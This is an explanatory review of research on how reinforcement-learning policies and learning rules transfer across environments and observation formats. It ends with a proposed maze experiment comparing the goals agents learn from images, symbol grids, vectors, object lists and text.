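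### One policy for many physics tasks

A policy can run in several environments only if they share a format for observations and actions. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) created such a format with a two-dimensional physics simulation built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every environment, the agent controls all the motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The reward is +1 for success and −1 for touching red, plus a small amount for bringing the green shape closer to the blue one. Environments in this format can include a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap.

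The agent receives a set of entities rather than an image. Each entity is described by numbers such as its position, rotation and velocity. The agent's network is a transformer that accepts any number of entities in any order, so it works with both small and large scenes.

Matthews and colleagues generated tens of millions of random levels for training. Many were impossible or trivial, so they regularly tried out new batches and kept the levels with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest if it succeeds half the time. After 5 billion steps of PPO, they tested the agents on 74 hand-designed levels.

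The agents solved most of the small hand-made levels without any training on them. They solved fewer of the medium-sized ones, and their progress on large levels was slow and uneven. Matthews and colleagues suspect that the random generator produces more levels that can't be solved as scenes grow, which gives the agents less experience they can learn from.

They also tested whether an agent could steer unfamiliar bodies. They put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the screen, so the best the agent could do was move its body directly underneath it. The agent did this very well with a car and with a thruster-driven body, slightly less well with a snake, and noticeably less well with bodies picked from 2,000 random designs.

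Pretraining on random levels also helped agents learn harder tasks. Matthews and colleagues gave a pretrained agent some further training on each large hand-made level and compared it with agents trained on that level from scratch. The pretrained agent usually learned faster, although it was slower on one level with large obstacles. It mastered difficult hopping and walking tasks that agents trained from scratch could not complete consistently.

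In the most striking case, a car has to drive away from the goal, which at first reduces its reward, to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the goal in 1 billion steps. An agent trained on random levels succeeded about 5% of the time before any training on this one, which gave PPO some successes to reinforce, and a little further training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues saw this pattern in only two of the 74 levels. The comparison also favours the pretrained agent, which had already trained for 5 billion steps.

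Whether this counts as transfer between environments is debatable. The hand-made levels look very different from one another, but they share the same physics, goal and reward, and the random generator could in principle have produced all of them. They are arguably new levels of one very broad environment, so the test is closer to the usual one in Procgen than to a switch to a game with different rules. The results also concern only breadth, because the agents received lists of entities in both training and testing.

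### Ignoring detail to handle larger tasks

Policies can also carry over from small tasks to much larger ones. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) use a version of the children's game "hot and cold" to explain how this could work. The agent moves on an infinite grid and never sees its position. After each move, it observes only whether it has moved closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). It starts within three steps of the goal in training, but up to 50 steps away in testing.

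An agent that memorised the best move for each cell could not use what it had learned when it started so far away. An agent that remembers only its last few moves and signals can use the same rule at any distance. For example, if moving up and moving right both gave a warm signal, the goal is somewhere above and to the right. This agent treats all histories that end with the same few moves and signals as one abstract state.

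Mustakim and Lehnert prove a limit on how far such an agent's return in the test can fall below the best possible. Their Theorem 1 adds up two kinds of error:

- An abstract state may combine situations that differ in their rewards or in what happens next.
- The same abstract state may have different rewards or consequences in the test than it had in training.

The errors are averages over the situations that arise in the test, so rare situations matter little. The theorem adds the average errors for the best policy and for the agent's own policy, then multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards.

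Using more abstract states reduces the first kind of error, but it also makes the agent more likely to encounter abstract states that it never saw in training. A corollary describes this trade-off. With n abstract states and T training steps, one term in the bound is

(n − 1) / (T + n − 1),

which is the expected share of test time that the agent spends in abstract states it never visited in training. After 1,000 training steps, this share is 0.7% with eight abstract states and 50% with 1,001. The corollary assumes that the agent's visits to abstract states follow random patterns in training and testing, with every possible pattern equally likely. Real tasks need not behave this way.

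The hot-and-cold game shows the same trade-off, since the agent did best with a small number of abstract states, but not the smallest possible. When it started 50 steps from the goal, remembering four steps worked much better than remembering one or two. Remembering more than four made the results worse because the agent increasingly met sequences that were absent from training and then had to move at random.

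The theorem covers only cases where training and testing differ in their starting positions and share the same rules, rewards, actions and signals. In the experiment, the researchers chose the abstraction themselves and calculated the policy by listing every history that could occur in training, so the result does not show that an agent would discover a good abstraction by trial and error.

The bound can also be very loose. If γ is 0.99, an average error of just over 0.01 in the transition probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2, makes the bound larger than the most any agent could lose.

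A second example shows that training must still cover every relevant case. The agent starts in a corridor and sees a sign that points left or right towards the goal, then sees nothing else useful. If it remembers only the sign, it can learn in short corridors and succeed in long ones. An agent that relies on its whole history soon drops to chance as the corridors get longer. But if every sign in training points right, even an agent with the ideal abstraction, which keeps only the sign, cannot learn what to do when a sign points left.

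The theorem applies to both images and numbers, but it suggests that exact coordinates can be a disadvantage if they lead an agent to learn a separate response for each cell. A neural network may avoid this by learning a rule that applies to many coordinates, but Mustakim and Lehnert used a lookup table, which cannot learn such a rule.

### A learning rule discovered by computer

Training methods are easier to move between environments than policies are, but they may stop working well in the new environment. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that replaying high-regret levels helped agents learn the intended goal in symbol mazes. Matthews and colleagues found that two methods from the same family did no better than training on random levels in Kinetix, although this study measured agents' success rather than which goal they learned.

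People designed PPO and those methods by hand. *Disco RL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes an alternative in which a neural network, called the meta-network, replaces the usual equations for updating an agent. The meta-network uses the agent's rewards and predictions to determine how the agent's policy and predictions should change. At first, its weights are random, and so are the changes it makes.

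Oh and colleagues trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment, to improve the meta-network. They measured how well the agents performed after their updates and calculated how to adjust the meta-network so that future agents would do better. After many rounds, they fixed the meta-network's weights and used it to train new agents in other environments.

| Learning rule | Environments used for discovery | Unseen environments used for testing |
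|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | Procgen, DMLab-30 (tasks in three-dimensional worlds), Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, Procgen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |

Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some whose observations and actions were very different from those used for discovery. The rules improved as the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments increased. This supports the argument for variety, but Disco103's additional environments were also more challenging than the Atari games, so comparing the two rules does not separate the effect of more environments from that of harder ones.

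Variety in the training environments may not always be essential. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) found that a rule learned only in toy environments could train agents to play Atari games reasonably well. However, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) treats results from rules trained on gridworlds with caution, because some of the test environments, such as one with a simulated humanoid, are very different from gridworlds.

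### From images to lists of numbers

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) provides evidence on whether a learning rule discovered with images also works without them. The rule, Disco103, came from agents that learned from images with convolutional networks. Gaspard used it to train small fully connected networks on two control tasks, where the input was a state vector, and four Atari games, where the input was the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen.

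The table gives each method's average score across five agents after 4 million steps; higher is better. DQN is the human-designed comparison. The last two columns show a rule that Gaspard discovered without images, before and after its training.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN | Gaspard's rule, untrained | Gaspard's rule, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 | −499 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 | −185 | 47 |
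| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 | 150 | 178 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 | 161 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 | 75 | 189 |

Agents trained with Disco103 clearly learned something useful in every task except Breakout, so a learning rule can carry over from images to lists of numbers. They also had a higher average score than DQN in Qbert and Seaquest, but results varied so much between agents that neither difference is reliable. Gaspard did not train image agents under the same conditions, so the experiment does not show how much the switch reduced performance. The agents were also much smaller than those in the original Atari tests and had far less training.

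Gaspard's own rule is a useful comparison because it never involved images. Gaspard discovered it in 16 environments whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Each had a state of 32 numbers, four possible actions and a reward at every step. In these environments and four others from the same generator, the rule closed 88–98% of the gap between random play and DQN, averaged over each group of environments. In the six human-designed tasks, it closed only 19–65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN.

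A change from images to numbers cannot explain this drop. The human-designed tasks differ from the random environments in other ways, such as having longer episodes and sometimes sparser rewards. Gaspard also used only 225 million steps for discovery, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57, so a longer run might have produced a better rule.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports that the ranking of Disco103 and DQN also changes from one small, simple task to another. In CatchStream, a continuous ball-catching game, Disco103 had a normalised score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for DQN. In a tracking task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73.

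Environments also differ in the size of their rewards, which can disrupt a learning method even if the best policy stays the same. In an episodic version of the catching game, the learning rule Disco103 still worked when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. The rule relied partly on a memory it builds up during training. When Luo kept that memory at zero, the rule no longer worked with rewards below their normal size.

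Luo also found that one apparent advantage of Disco103 over DQN came from the two methods storing different amounts of past experience. Disco103 seemed to recover much better when the controls were reversed halfway through training, but DQN did slightly better once Luo gave them equal storage.

### Language models trained in one environment

Agents based on language models read observations and write actions as text. One model can therefore act in a web shop, a puzzle and a simulated laboratory without any change to its input or output format. This makes it easy to train a policy in one environment and test it in another with different rules.

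Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this with four environments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. In WebShop, the agent must find a product that matches a request. In ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in SciWorld it carries out laboratory experiments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent must push a box to a target without getting it stuck.

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model that almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. For their main comparison of all four environments, they first trained it on expert solutions from SciWorld and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning for 150 steps, each in one environment, and tested each copy in the other three. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

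The table shows how many percentage points success rates changed from before reinforcement learning. Episode length is the average number of actions the starting model took, counting each failed attempt as 50 actions.

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Episode length | Change in training environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
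| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Every copy got better in its own environment and worse in all three others. The experiment measures how well the model retained its existing abilities and provides no evidence that new skills carried over.

Liu and colleagues found that two properties of the training environment predicted better retention: more information in each observation, measured in characters, and harder planning, measured by episode length. SciWorld and Sokoban ranked fairly high on both measures, whereas WebShop had short episodes and ALFWorld had short observations.

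The realism of the training environment did not predict how much performance an agent retained in another environment. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld more than it resembles Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, but the copy trained on ALFWorld succeeded in 10% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 13% for the copy trained on Sokoban.

Four environments are too few to establish which properties matter, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative. Their measure of planning is also rough, because a model may take many steps out of confusion.

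Another possible explanation is that models forget more when they learn more. To test this, the researchers trained the Sokoban copy for twice as long. Its success rate in Sokoban rose by about 68 points in total, more than the ALFWorld copy gained in ALFWorld, but it lost an average of 4.7 points elsewhere, compared with 6.7 for the ALFWorld copy. The Sokoban copy did lose more after the extra training than before it, so the amount learned probably matters too.

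The evidence for rich observations is stronger because the researchers changed them directly. They added irrelevant text, such as a mention of a monitor displaying a random shopping page, to about half of the training episodes in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban. Of the nine test scores in other environments, seven improved, one stayed the same and one fell slightly. The largest improvement was in ALFWorld, where the success rate of the copy trained in WebShop rose from 17% to 25.8%. This was the only one of the nine scores to exceed the starting model's.

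This is compatible with the experiments by Song and colleagues, in which irrelevant inputs caused overfitting. Those inputs depended on the state, so an agent could use them as a shortcut within a training level. Liu and colleagues' random text, by contrast, doesn't help the model choose an action, so the model has to learn to ignore it.

Reasoning in words before acting also affected what carried over. The copy trained on ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it could reason and 1% when it could not. Its success in ALFWorld fell much less without reasoning. In a few other cases, turning off reasoning improved results in an unfamiliar environment.

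### Adding more environments

In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined whether a single way of improving language-model agents works in many environments. They used coding agents to create text environments at an average cost of about $4 each, and kept 36 with 358 levels in total. The environments vary in their rules, how they give rewards and how much the agent can see.

In most of the learning methods, another language model analyses the agent's attempts and rewrites either the agent's instructions or the program that runs it, leaving the agent's model weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues created eight versions of this approach by combining two ways of analysing the attempts, two parts of the agent to rewrite and two rules for choosing which agents to keep. They tested all eight on six environments and four of them on all 36 environments. Scores are percentages of the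 estimated maximum reward.

| Environments | Language model | No learning | Best single method | Best method for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 46.3 |
| 36 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.4 | 42.4 | 47.8 |

The best single method gained eight points with six environments but only three with 36. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no fixed method works well across such varied environments. The language model and the number of methods also changed, which weakens the comparison. They also plot the average gain as they add environments, but in order from the largest gain to the smallest, so the average was bound to fall.

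The results for individual environments are more convincing. In one of the six, a method that rewrote the agent's instructions raised its score from 63% to 89%. The same method with a different rule for choosing which agents to keep lowered the score to 52%. Choosing the best method for each environment should therefore help, although the last column of the table probably overstates the benefit because it shows the highest of several noisy scores.

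AutoEnv does not test whether training in many environments produces a better agent. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using short text games. Its agent plays ten games in a row that share a hidden pattern. In one example, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always one of the same few numbers. An agent that notices this can solve later games in a few guesses instead of searching the whole range.

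Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, another small language model, with a reward for its total score over all ten games. They trained some copies in one environment, one copy in four, and others in three of the four, and tested this last group in the environment left out. The table gives the average total score in each environment. In Word Ladder, the agent changes one word into another step by step, and in Secretary, it decides whether to accept each candidate as they appear.

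| Test environment | No training | Trained in the other three | Trained in this one | Trained in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 6.28 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 7.25 | 8.55 |
| Word Ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.80 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 7.19 | 9.54 |

Training in all four environments beat training only in the test environment by 19% on average. The improvement ranged from 1% in Word Ladder to 33% in Secretary. Experience in one game therefore seems to help in others, but the broader training included every test environment, so this does not test transfer to an unfamiliar one.

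The copies that had never trained in the test environment beat the untrained model by 14% on average. This transfer was small, between 2% and 25% of the improvement from training in all four environments. It is also unclear whether the copies learned to look for patterns across games or just became better at playing text games. Comparing them with copies trained on single games from the same three environments would help to separate these explanations.

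Mittal and colleagues found that training in three environments improved performance in a fourth, whereas Liu and colleagues found that training in one reduced performance in the others. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not show whether variety explains the difference. Mittal and colleagues' games also resemble one another more than Liu and colleagues' web shop resembles their box puzzle. To test the effect of variety, an experiment would have to vary the number of training environments while keeping the model, the amount of training and the test environment the same.

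### Does pretraining explain the transfer?

A sceptic could object that these results are weak evidence about agents trained from scratch. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model has been trained on text about fridges, shops and number games, whereas a maze agent starts with random weights and learns only from mazes.

Some evidence supports this objection. Zhang and colleagues reversed the usual meanings of words in environments without changing the rules, as if poison restored health and water reduced it. The agents' performance fell by 68.8%. They had evidently relied heavily on what they already knew about the words, whereas an agent trained from scratch would have had no such prior knowledge.

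Liu and colleagues' results also depended on earlier training. Their model's performance in SciWorld stayed near zero, even after extensive reinforcement learning, until they gave it examples of successful solutions. Earlier training also influenced what the model forgot. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning in WebShop for two starting models. One had trained on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, and the other had received only a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop.

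| Test environment | Without example training | With example training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| Sokoban | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

The examples covered ALFWorld and protected the model's performance there, but its performance in Sokoban, which they did not cover, became more fragile. A maze agent trained from scratch in one environment has no comparable abilities in other environments to lose, so the properties that helped Liu and colleagues' model keep its abilities may be irrelevant to such an agent.

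Pretraining does not provide everything these tasks require. Mittal and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. In a number game where the answer was always one of the same three values, all three models started each search from scratch. Training over sequences of games improved Qwen3-8B's use of earlier experience, so it learned at least some things it did not normally do before.

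The objection does not apply to Kinetix or Disco103, because Kinetix agents started with random weights and learned everything from physics tasks, and Disco103 trains new agents from scratch. Both are better evidence about the kind of agent used in maze experiments. Zhang and colleagues' finding that the best method depends on the environment also agrees with Tomar and colleagues' results from image agents without such pretraining, so the evidence for it does not come only from language models.

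### Different descriptions of the same environment

Most of the evidence from language models concerns breadth, because the agents read text in both training and testing, but two results bear on how an observation presents the state. Reversing the word meanings changed only the description of the environment, yet the agents lost most of their performance. Liu and colleagues first gave their model Sokoban as a grid of symbols, and reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement. It succeeded only after they listed the coordinates of the walls, the player, the box and the target.

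Both descriptions of the Sokoban puzzle are text, so the type of input is too broad a category to predict what an agent will learn. The advantage of coordinates may also be specific to language models, which read a grid as a sequence of characters and have to work out which symbols are above or below each other. A convolutional network receives that spatial arrangement directly.

AutoEnv's software could support a closer comparison because it can present the same environment as text or as an image. It does this by keeping the environment's rules separate from the information the agent receives and from how that information looks. Zhang and colleagues generated some examples with images, but their main experiments used only text.

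## How to test whether a result depends on images

No experiment described so far compares the goals that agents learn from images with those they learn from other observations of the same maze. Song and colleagues came close when they kept an environment's rules fixed and changed only the observation, but they measured reward rather than goals. The experiment proposed below would measure goals, and nobody has tested its predictions.

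### A matched maze

The test starts with the maze that Brown and Young used, keeping the same size, moves and reward. There are nine objects, one for each combination of three colours (red, blue and green) and three shapes (cross, diamond and ring). Black is left out because the walls are black.

Every training maze contains the goal and a distractor that differs from it in both colour and shape. Without the distractor, an agent that receives coordinates could go to the only position listed and ignore colour and shape. The distractor makes the agent tell the two objects apart, which it can do equally well by colour or by shape. In the test, the goal's colour and shape appear on different objects. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, chooses between a red ring and a blue cross.

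A program generates the levels in advance, and agents with the same random seed get the same levels in the same order, one per episode. A second program converts each state into one of five types of observation.

| Observation | What the agent receives | Size | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB image | 128 × 128 pixels in three colour channels | 49,152 numbers | Convolutional or fully connected |
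| Symbol grid | A sheet of 8 × 8 zeros and ones for walls, the agent, each colour and each shape | 512 numbers | Convolutional or fully connected |
| Flat vector | 64 entries for walls, the agent's position, and the position, colour and shape of both objects | 82 numbers | Fully connected |
| Object list | One entry for each wall, object and agent, in no fixed order | About 15 entries of 11 numbers | Transformer |
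| Text | A sentence for each entry in the object list | Varies | Transformer |

The text network should start from random weights, because a pretrained language model would already associate words such as "red" and "cross" with other things.

When replacing images with another kind of observation, it is easy to change other parts of the environment by accident. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes two versions of a T-shaped maze, one with bits as observations and one with images. The image version also has a shorter corridor and a larger penalty for each step, to speed up learning. These changes were reasonable because the purpose was to compare networks, but comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of images.

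### Checking that the information is the same

A researcher can use Park and colleagues' formal condition that every possible observation must correspond to exactly one underlying state. To test it, the researcher can write a decoder for each of the five observations and check that it recovers every wall, position, colour and shape in every level. The decoder would fail on an image in which an object had shrunk to nothing, as lines did in Langosco and colleagues' maze. It would also fail on an image in which the agent's grey circle hid a distractor it was standing on, although the symbol grid would still show both.

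An observation can also contain information that the agent should not have. If the program always lists the goal before the distractor, the vector agent can learn to go to the first object listed. The program therefore has to randomise the order in each episode, in the vector, the object list and the text.

Information that a decoder can recover may still be hard for a network to extract. Researchers could measure this difficulty by training each network directly to identify the colour, shape and position of the objects. If a network identifies colours perfectly but confuses rings with diamonds, that difference could explain a preference for colour independently of reward.

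### Separating the input from the network

Changing the kind of observation usually requires changing the network too, so either change could cause a difference in results. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 45 Atari games so that an agent can receive either the screen or a list of numbers describing the objects on it. Its PPO agents processed the screen with a convolutional network and the objects with a fully connected one. The researchers gave the first fully connected layer 461 units so that the two networks would have similar numbers of weights. Agents learned differently from objects than from pixels, but the networks still had different inductive biases, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the network.

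The choice of network alone can greatly affect how well an agent generalises. When Song and colleagues trained various image networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, the networks that reached a perfect 10 in training scored from 3 to 6.5 on new levels. Network design can also affect generalisation when agents don't use images. Matthews and colleagues gave agents in Kinetix the same physical quantities either as a set of entities, for a transformer, or as one long vector, for a fully connected encoder. The vector agents did significantly worse on new levels, probably because swapping two identical objects changes the vector but not the scene.

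The solution is to give the same observation to different networks and different observations to the same network.

| Observation | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The original experiment | Removes the assumption that nearby pixels belong together |
| Image with its pixels in a fixed scrambled order | Makes that assumption false | Should give the same results as the normal image |
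| Symbol grid | Removes drawn shapes but keeps the network | Removes both |

The scrambling rearranges the pixels in the same way in every image, so it removes no information. A fully connected network should learn equally well from the original and scrambled images, so a clear difference would suggest a programming error.

Suppose most agents prefer shape when a convolutional network processes the normal image. If the preference disappears with a fully connected network, convolution is part of the cause. If it remains, the likelier cause is the way the objects are drawn, such as how many pixels each shape covers. If the whole image is scrambled, a convolutional network might not learn the maze at all, and its preferences would then mean little. Scrambling only the pixels within each cell, in the same way for every cell, would break up the outline of a cross but leave the layout of the maze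 intact.

The symbol grid needs to be enlarged for Brown and Young's network. The network's first layer processes patches of 8 × 8 pixels, so one patch would cover the whole grid and the layer would act like a fully connected one. Repeating each symbol over a 16 × 16 block makes the sheets as large as the image. The same network can then process both, with only the number of input channels changed.

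On average, neither network should produce a preference between colour and shape in the symbol grid, because swapping the colour and shape sheets would leave the training problem unchanged. Comparing the two networks on this grid is more useful for testing other findings, such as whether agents keep preferences from an earlier goal or go to a corner where the goal used to be.

### Predictions that could fail

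The same symmetry applies to the flat vector. If colours and shapes are both encoded as zeros and ones, the average preference for shape should disappear, although individual agents may still prefer one or the other by chance. This prediction is very likely to hold, so testing it is mainly a check on the design. A failure would mean that something in the levels or the program treated colour and shape unequally.

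Multiplying the colour entries by five is a riskier test. Suppose the network values an object by multiplying each input x by a weight w and adding up the results. Each update changes w in proportion to x, so the contribution w·x grows in proportion to x². Colour's contribution would then grow 25 times as fast as shape's. PPO programs usually use Adam, an optimiser that makes the updates to different weights more similar in size, which would bring the factor closer to five. Either way, agents should favour colour. Multiplying the shape entries instead should make them favour shape.

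Researchers could measure these effects with Brown and Young's matrix S, fitted separately for each observation and network. Each number on the diagonal of SSᵀ gives the strength of one feature, and the other numbers measure how training on one feature affects the value of another. With six features, the model has 23 adjustable numbers instead of 57. If the latent variables start at zero, multiplying all of SSᵀ by the same factor does not change the final preferences, so only ratios within a matrix are comparable between conditions.

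The table gives rough predictions for an agent trained on red crosses that chooses between a red ring and a blue cross. They come from the projection formula with Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698. They don't account for the distractor in training or the episodes in which the agent reaches neither object.

| Observation | Strength of shape ÷ strength of colour | Share of choices for the blue cross |
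|---|---|---|
| Image, with Brown and Young's fitted matrix | 2.0 | 63% |
| Vector with equal entries | 1 | 50% |
| Vector with colours multiplied by five | 0.04 to 0.2 | 21–28% |
| Vector with shapes multiplied by five | 5 to 25 | 72–79% |

If the factor of five had no effect on the agents, the scale of an input would not explain which features dominate in these networks. Before concluding this, researchers would have to check that the program had not rescaled its inputs, as many do. Delfosse and colleagues, for example, convert every number in their object lists to a range from 0 to 1, which would cancel the multiplication.

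The off-diagonal entries provide another test. In Brown and Young's matrix, the entries are −1.46 for cross and ring and −1.18 for diamond and ring, so training on one shape in either pair lowers the value of the other. If this happens because the drawings share pixels, the entries should be much closer to zero when the agent receives a vector with a separate input for each shape.

Preferences from an earlier goal should persist with all five observations, because the projection formula doesn't refer to pixels. If they persisted only in agents that see images, one of the best-supported findings from the visual maze would depend on the encoding.

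### How many agents

The number of agents matters more than the number of test episodes, because preferences vary with the random seed. If half of all agents would prefer shape, the share in a sample of 100, the size that Ramanauskas and Şimşek usually used, has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about seven points. One hundred agents per condition would therefore easily distinguish 80% from 50%, but not 60% from 50%. Measuring a difference to within five points, with 95% confidence, would take about 770 agents per condition.

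The 100 agents should be spread over all nine goals. Otherwise the result could depend on one unusually strong shape, such as the cross, and there would be too little variety to fit S.

Detecting rare behaviour requires many more agents. If one agent in 500 shows a behaviour, the probability of seeing at least one such agent among n is 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ, which is 18% for 100 agents and reaches 95% at about 1,500. The rate is also hard to estimate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one such agent among 512, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

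### Changing the reward and the actions

Once the effect of the observation is clear, researchers can change only the reward, and then only the actions. Two of the conditions would be enough for these tests, the image with a convolutional network and the vector with equal entries.

One alternative reward removes the penalty for each step, leaving only the +1 at the goal. Another adds a small reward for getting closer to the goal. Matthews and colleagues use a term of this kind in Kinetix. It equals κ(dₜ − dₜ₊₁), where d is the distance to the target and κ is small enough to keep the term from dominating. In a maze, d should be the length of the shortest path, because a straight line may pass through walls. This extra reward does not indicate whether colour or shape matters, so a change in agents' preferences would mean that the frequency of reward affects which feature they learn. Agents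 would also learn faster, so researchers should compare them at the same success rate as well as after the same number of steps.

The easiest way to change the actions is to add 11 that do nothing, as in the Procgen maze. A larger change is to replace the four moves with turning left, turning right and moving forward. The direction the agent faces then becomes part of the state, so every observation has to show it. The agents with four moves should see a direction too, even though it has no effect on them, so that the observation doesn't change along with the actions.

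Matthews and colleagues have already varied observations and actions together, training agents on their 74 hand-made levels with each combination of pixels or entities and discrete or continuous controls, using five seeds. Discrete controls worked better than continuous ones, while entities were only slightly better than pixels. They measured success, so the experiment does not show whether the type of observation or control affected the agents' goals.

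### Testbeds that already offer several observations

Several existing environments could extend the test beyond a custom maze, though each would need changes.

*OGBench* (2024) is a collection of tasks such as steering a simulated robot through a maze or moving a cube, most of them available with state vectors or pixels. Agents learn from recorded behaviour, so one agent can train on images and another on state vectors from the same recordings. But *OGBench* normally gives the agent the state it should reach, which leaves it little room to infer the wrong goal. Versions with a single fixed goal avoid this problem. According to *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025), the reward in these versions is minus the number of subtasks remaining, which is always −1 or 0 in the movement tasks. The reward therefore reflects partial progress only in tasks with several subtasks.

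*Craftax* (2024) provides symbolic and pixel versions of a survival game, and the symbolic version runs about ten times faster. The paper justifies offering both by arguing that abilities such as exploration and memory do not depend on the form of the observation, and that pixels only add the work of learning a representation. Training matched agents on the two versions would test whether the goals they learn are also independent of the form of the observation.

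MiniGrid, the library that includes the DoorKey and DistShift gridworlds, is closest to the proposed maze. Its keys, balls and boxes come in several colours, and it can represent them as symbols or pixels. The standard symbols are whole numbers, one for an object's type and one for its colour. Researchers would have to convert these to zeros and ones, because differences in scale could otherwise create a preference.

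| Testbed | Observations | What researchers can vary | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OGBench* | State vector, pixels | Task, and whether the agent receives the goal | Reward changes with the task |
| Kinetix | Entities, flat vector, pixels | Levels, type of control, extra reward for distance | A single image omits velocities, and colours determine the rules |
| *Craftax* | Symbols, pixels | Mainly the observation | One game |
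| MiniGrid | Symbols, pixels | Layout, objects and colours | Unequal scales in the standard symbols |
| JAXtari | Object list, pixels | Rewards, rules and appearance | Standard image processing removes colour |

JAXtari gives researchers the most control over rewards and rules. They can penalise shooting in Asteroids, for example, or replace every character with a plain rectangle, which removes shape but leaves the mechanics unchanged. The agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the normal games usually did worse in modified versions, even when the change made the game easier. But the standard setup converts the screen to greyscale, so red and blue objects of equal brightness look the same to the agent. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the best way to play, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret.

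*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) suggests useful intermediate observations for Atari. Its masks keep the objects in their places on the screen but remove the background. A convolutional network can process either the masks or the original image, so researchers can simplify the observation without changing the network.

### Costs and the case for keeping images

The proposal has 11 combinations of observation and network, counting the three versions of the vector separately. Two other rewards and two other action sets, each tested with images and vectors, add eight more conditions. If every run took 40 minutes, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, training 100 agents in each of the 19 conditions would take about 1,270 hours on one graphics processor. Looking for behaviour that occurs in one agent in 500 would take 1,000 hours for a single condition.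 Agents without images should train faster. In JAXtari, 100 million training steps took an average of 32 minutes with pixels and eight minutes with object lists.

A more basic objection is that a hand-made vector gives the agent features it should have to find for itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes inputs such as images as the strongest motivation for combining neural networks with reinforcement learning. The designer of the vector has already decided that the world consists of colours, shapes and positions. An agent trained on it cannot learn to rely on one colour channel or a few stray yellow pixels, because the vector does not contain them. Some of the wrong goals that matter most may depend on features that no designer would think to include.

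This is a good reason not to replace images with vectors, but vectors can still serve as a comparison. A finding that appears with both does not depend on the agent having to discover the features. If it appears only with images, the next step is to study how the agent discovers them.

Researchers could also make the state vector harder for the agent to interpret by multiplying it by a random matrix that preserves all the information, as Song and colleagues did. A single number then need not correspond to "red" or "cross", so the agent has to recover those features itself. This is still much easier than learning to recognise a cross in any cell of a picture.
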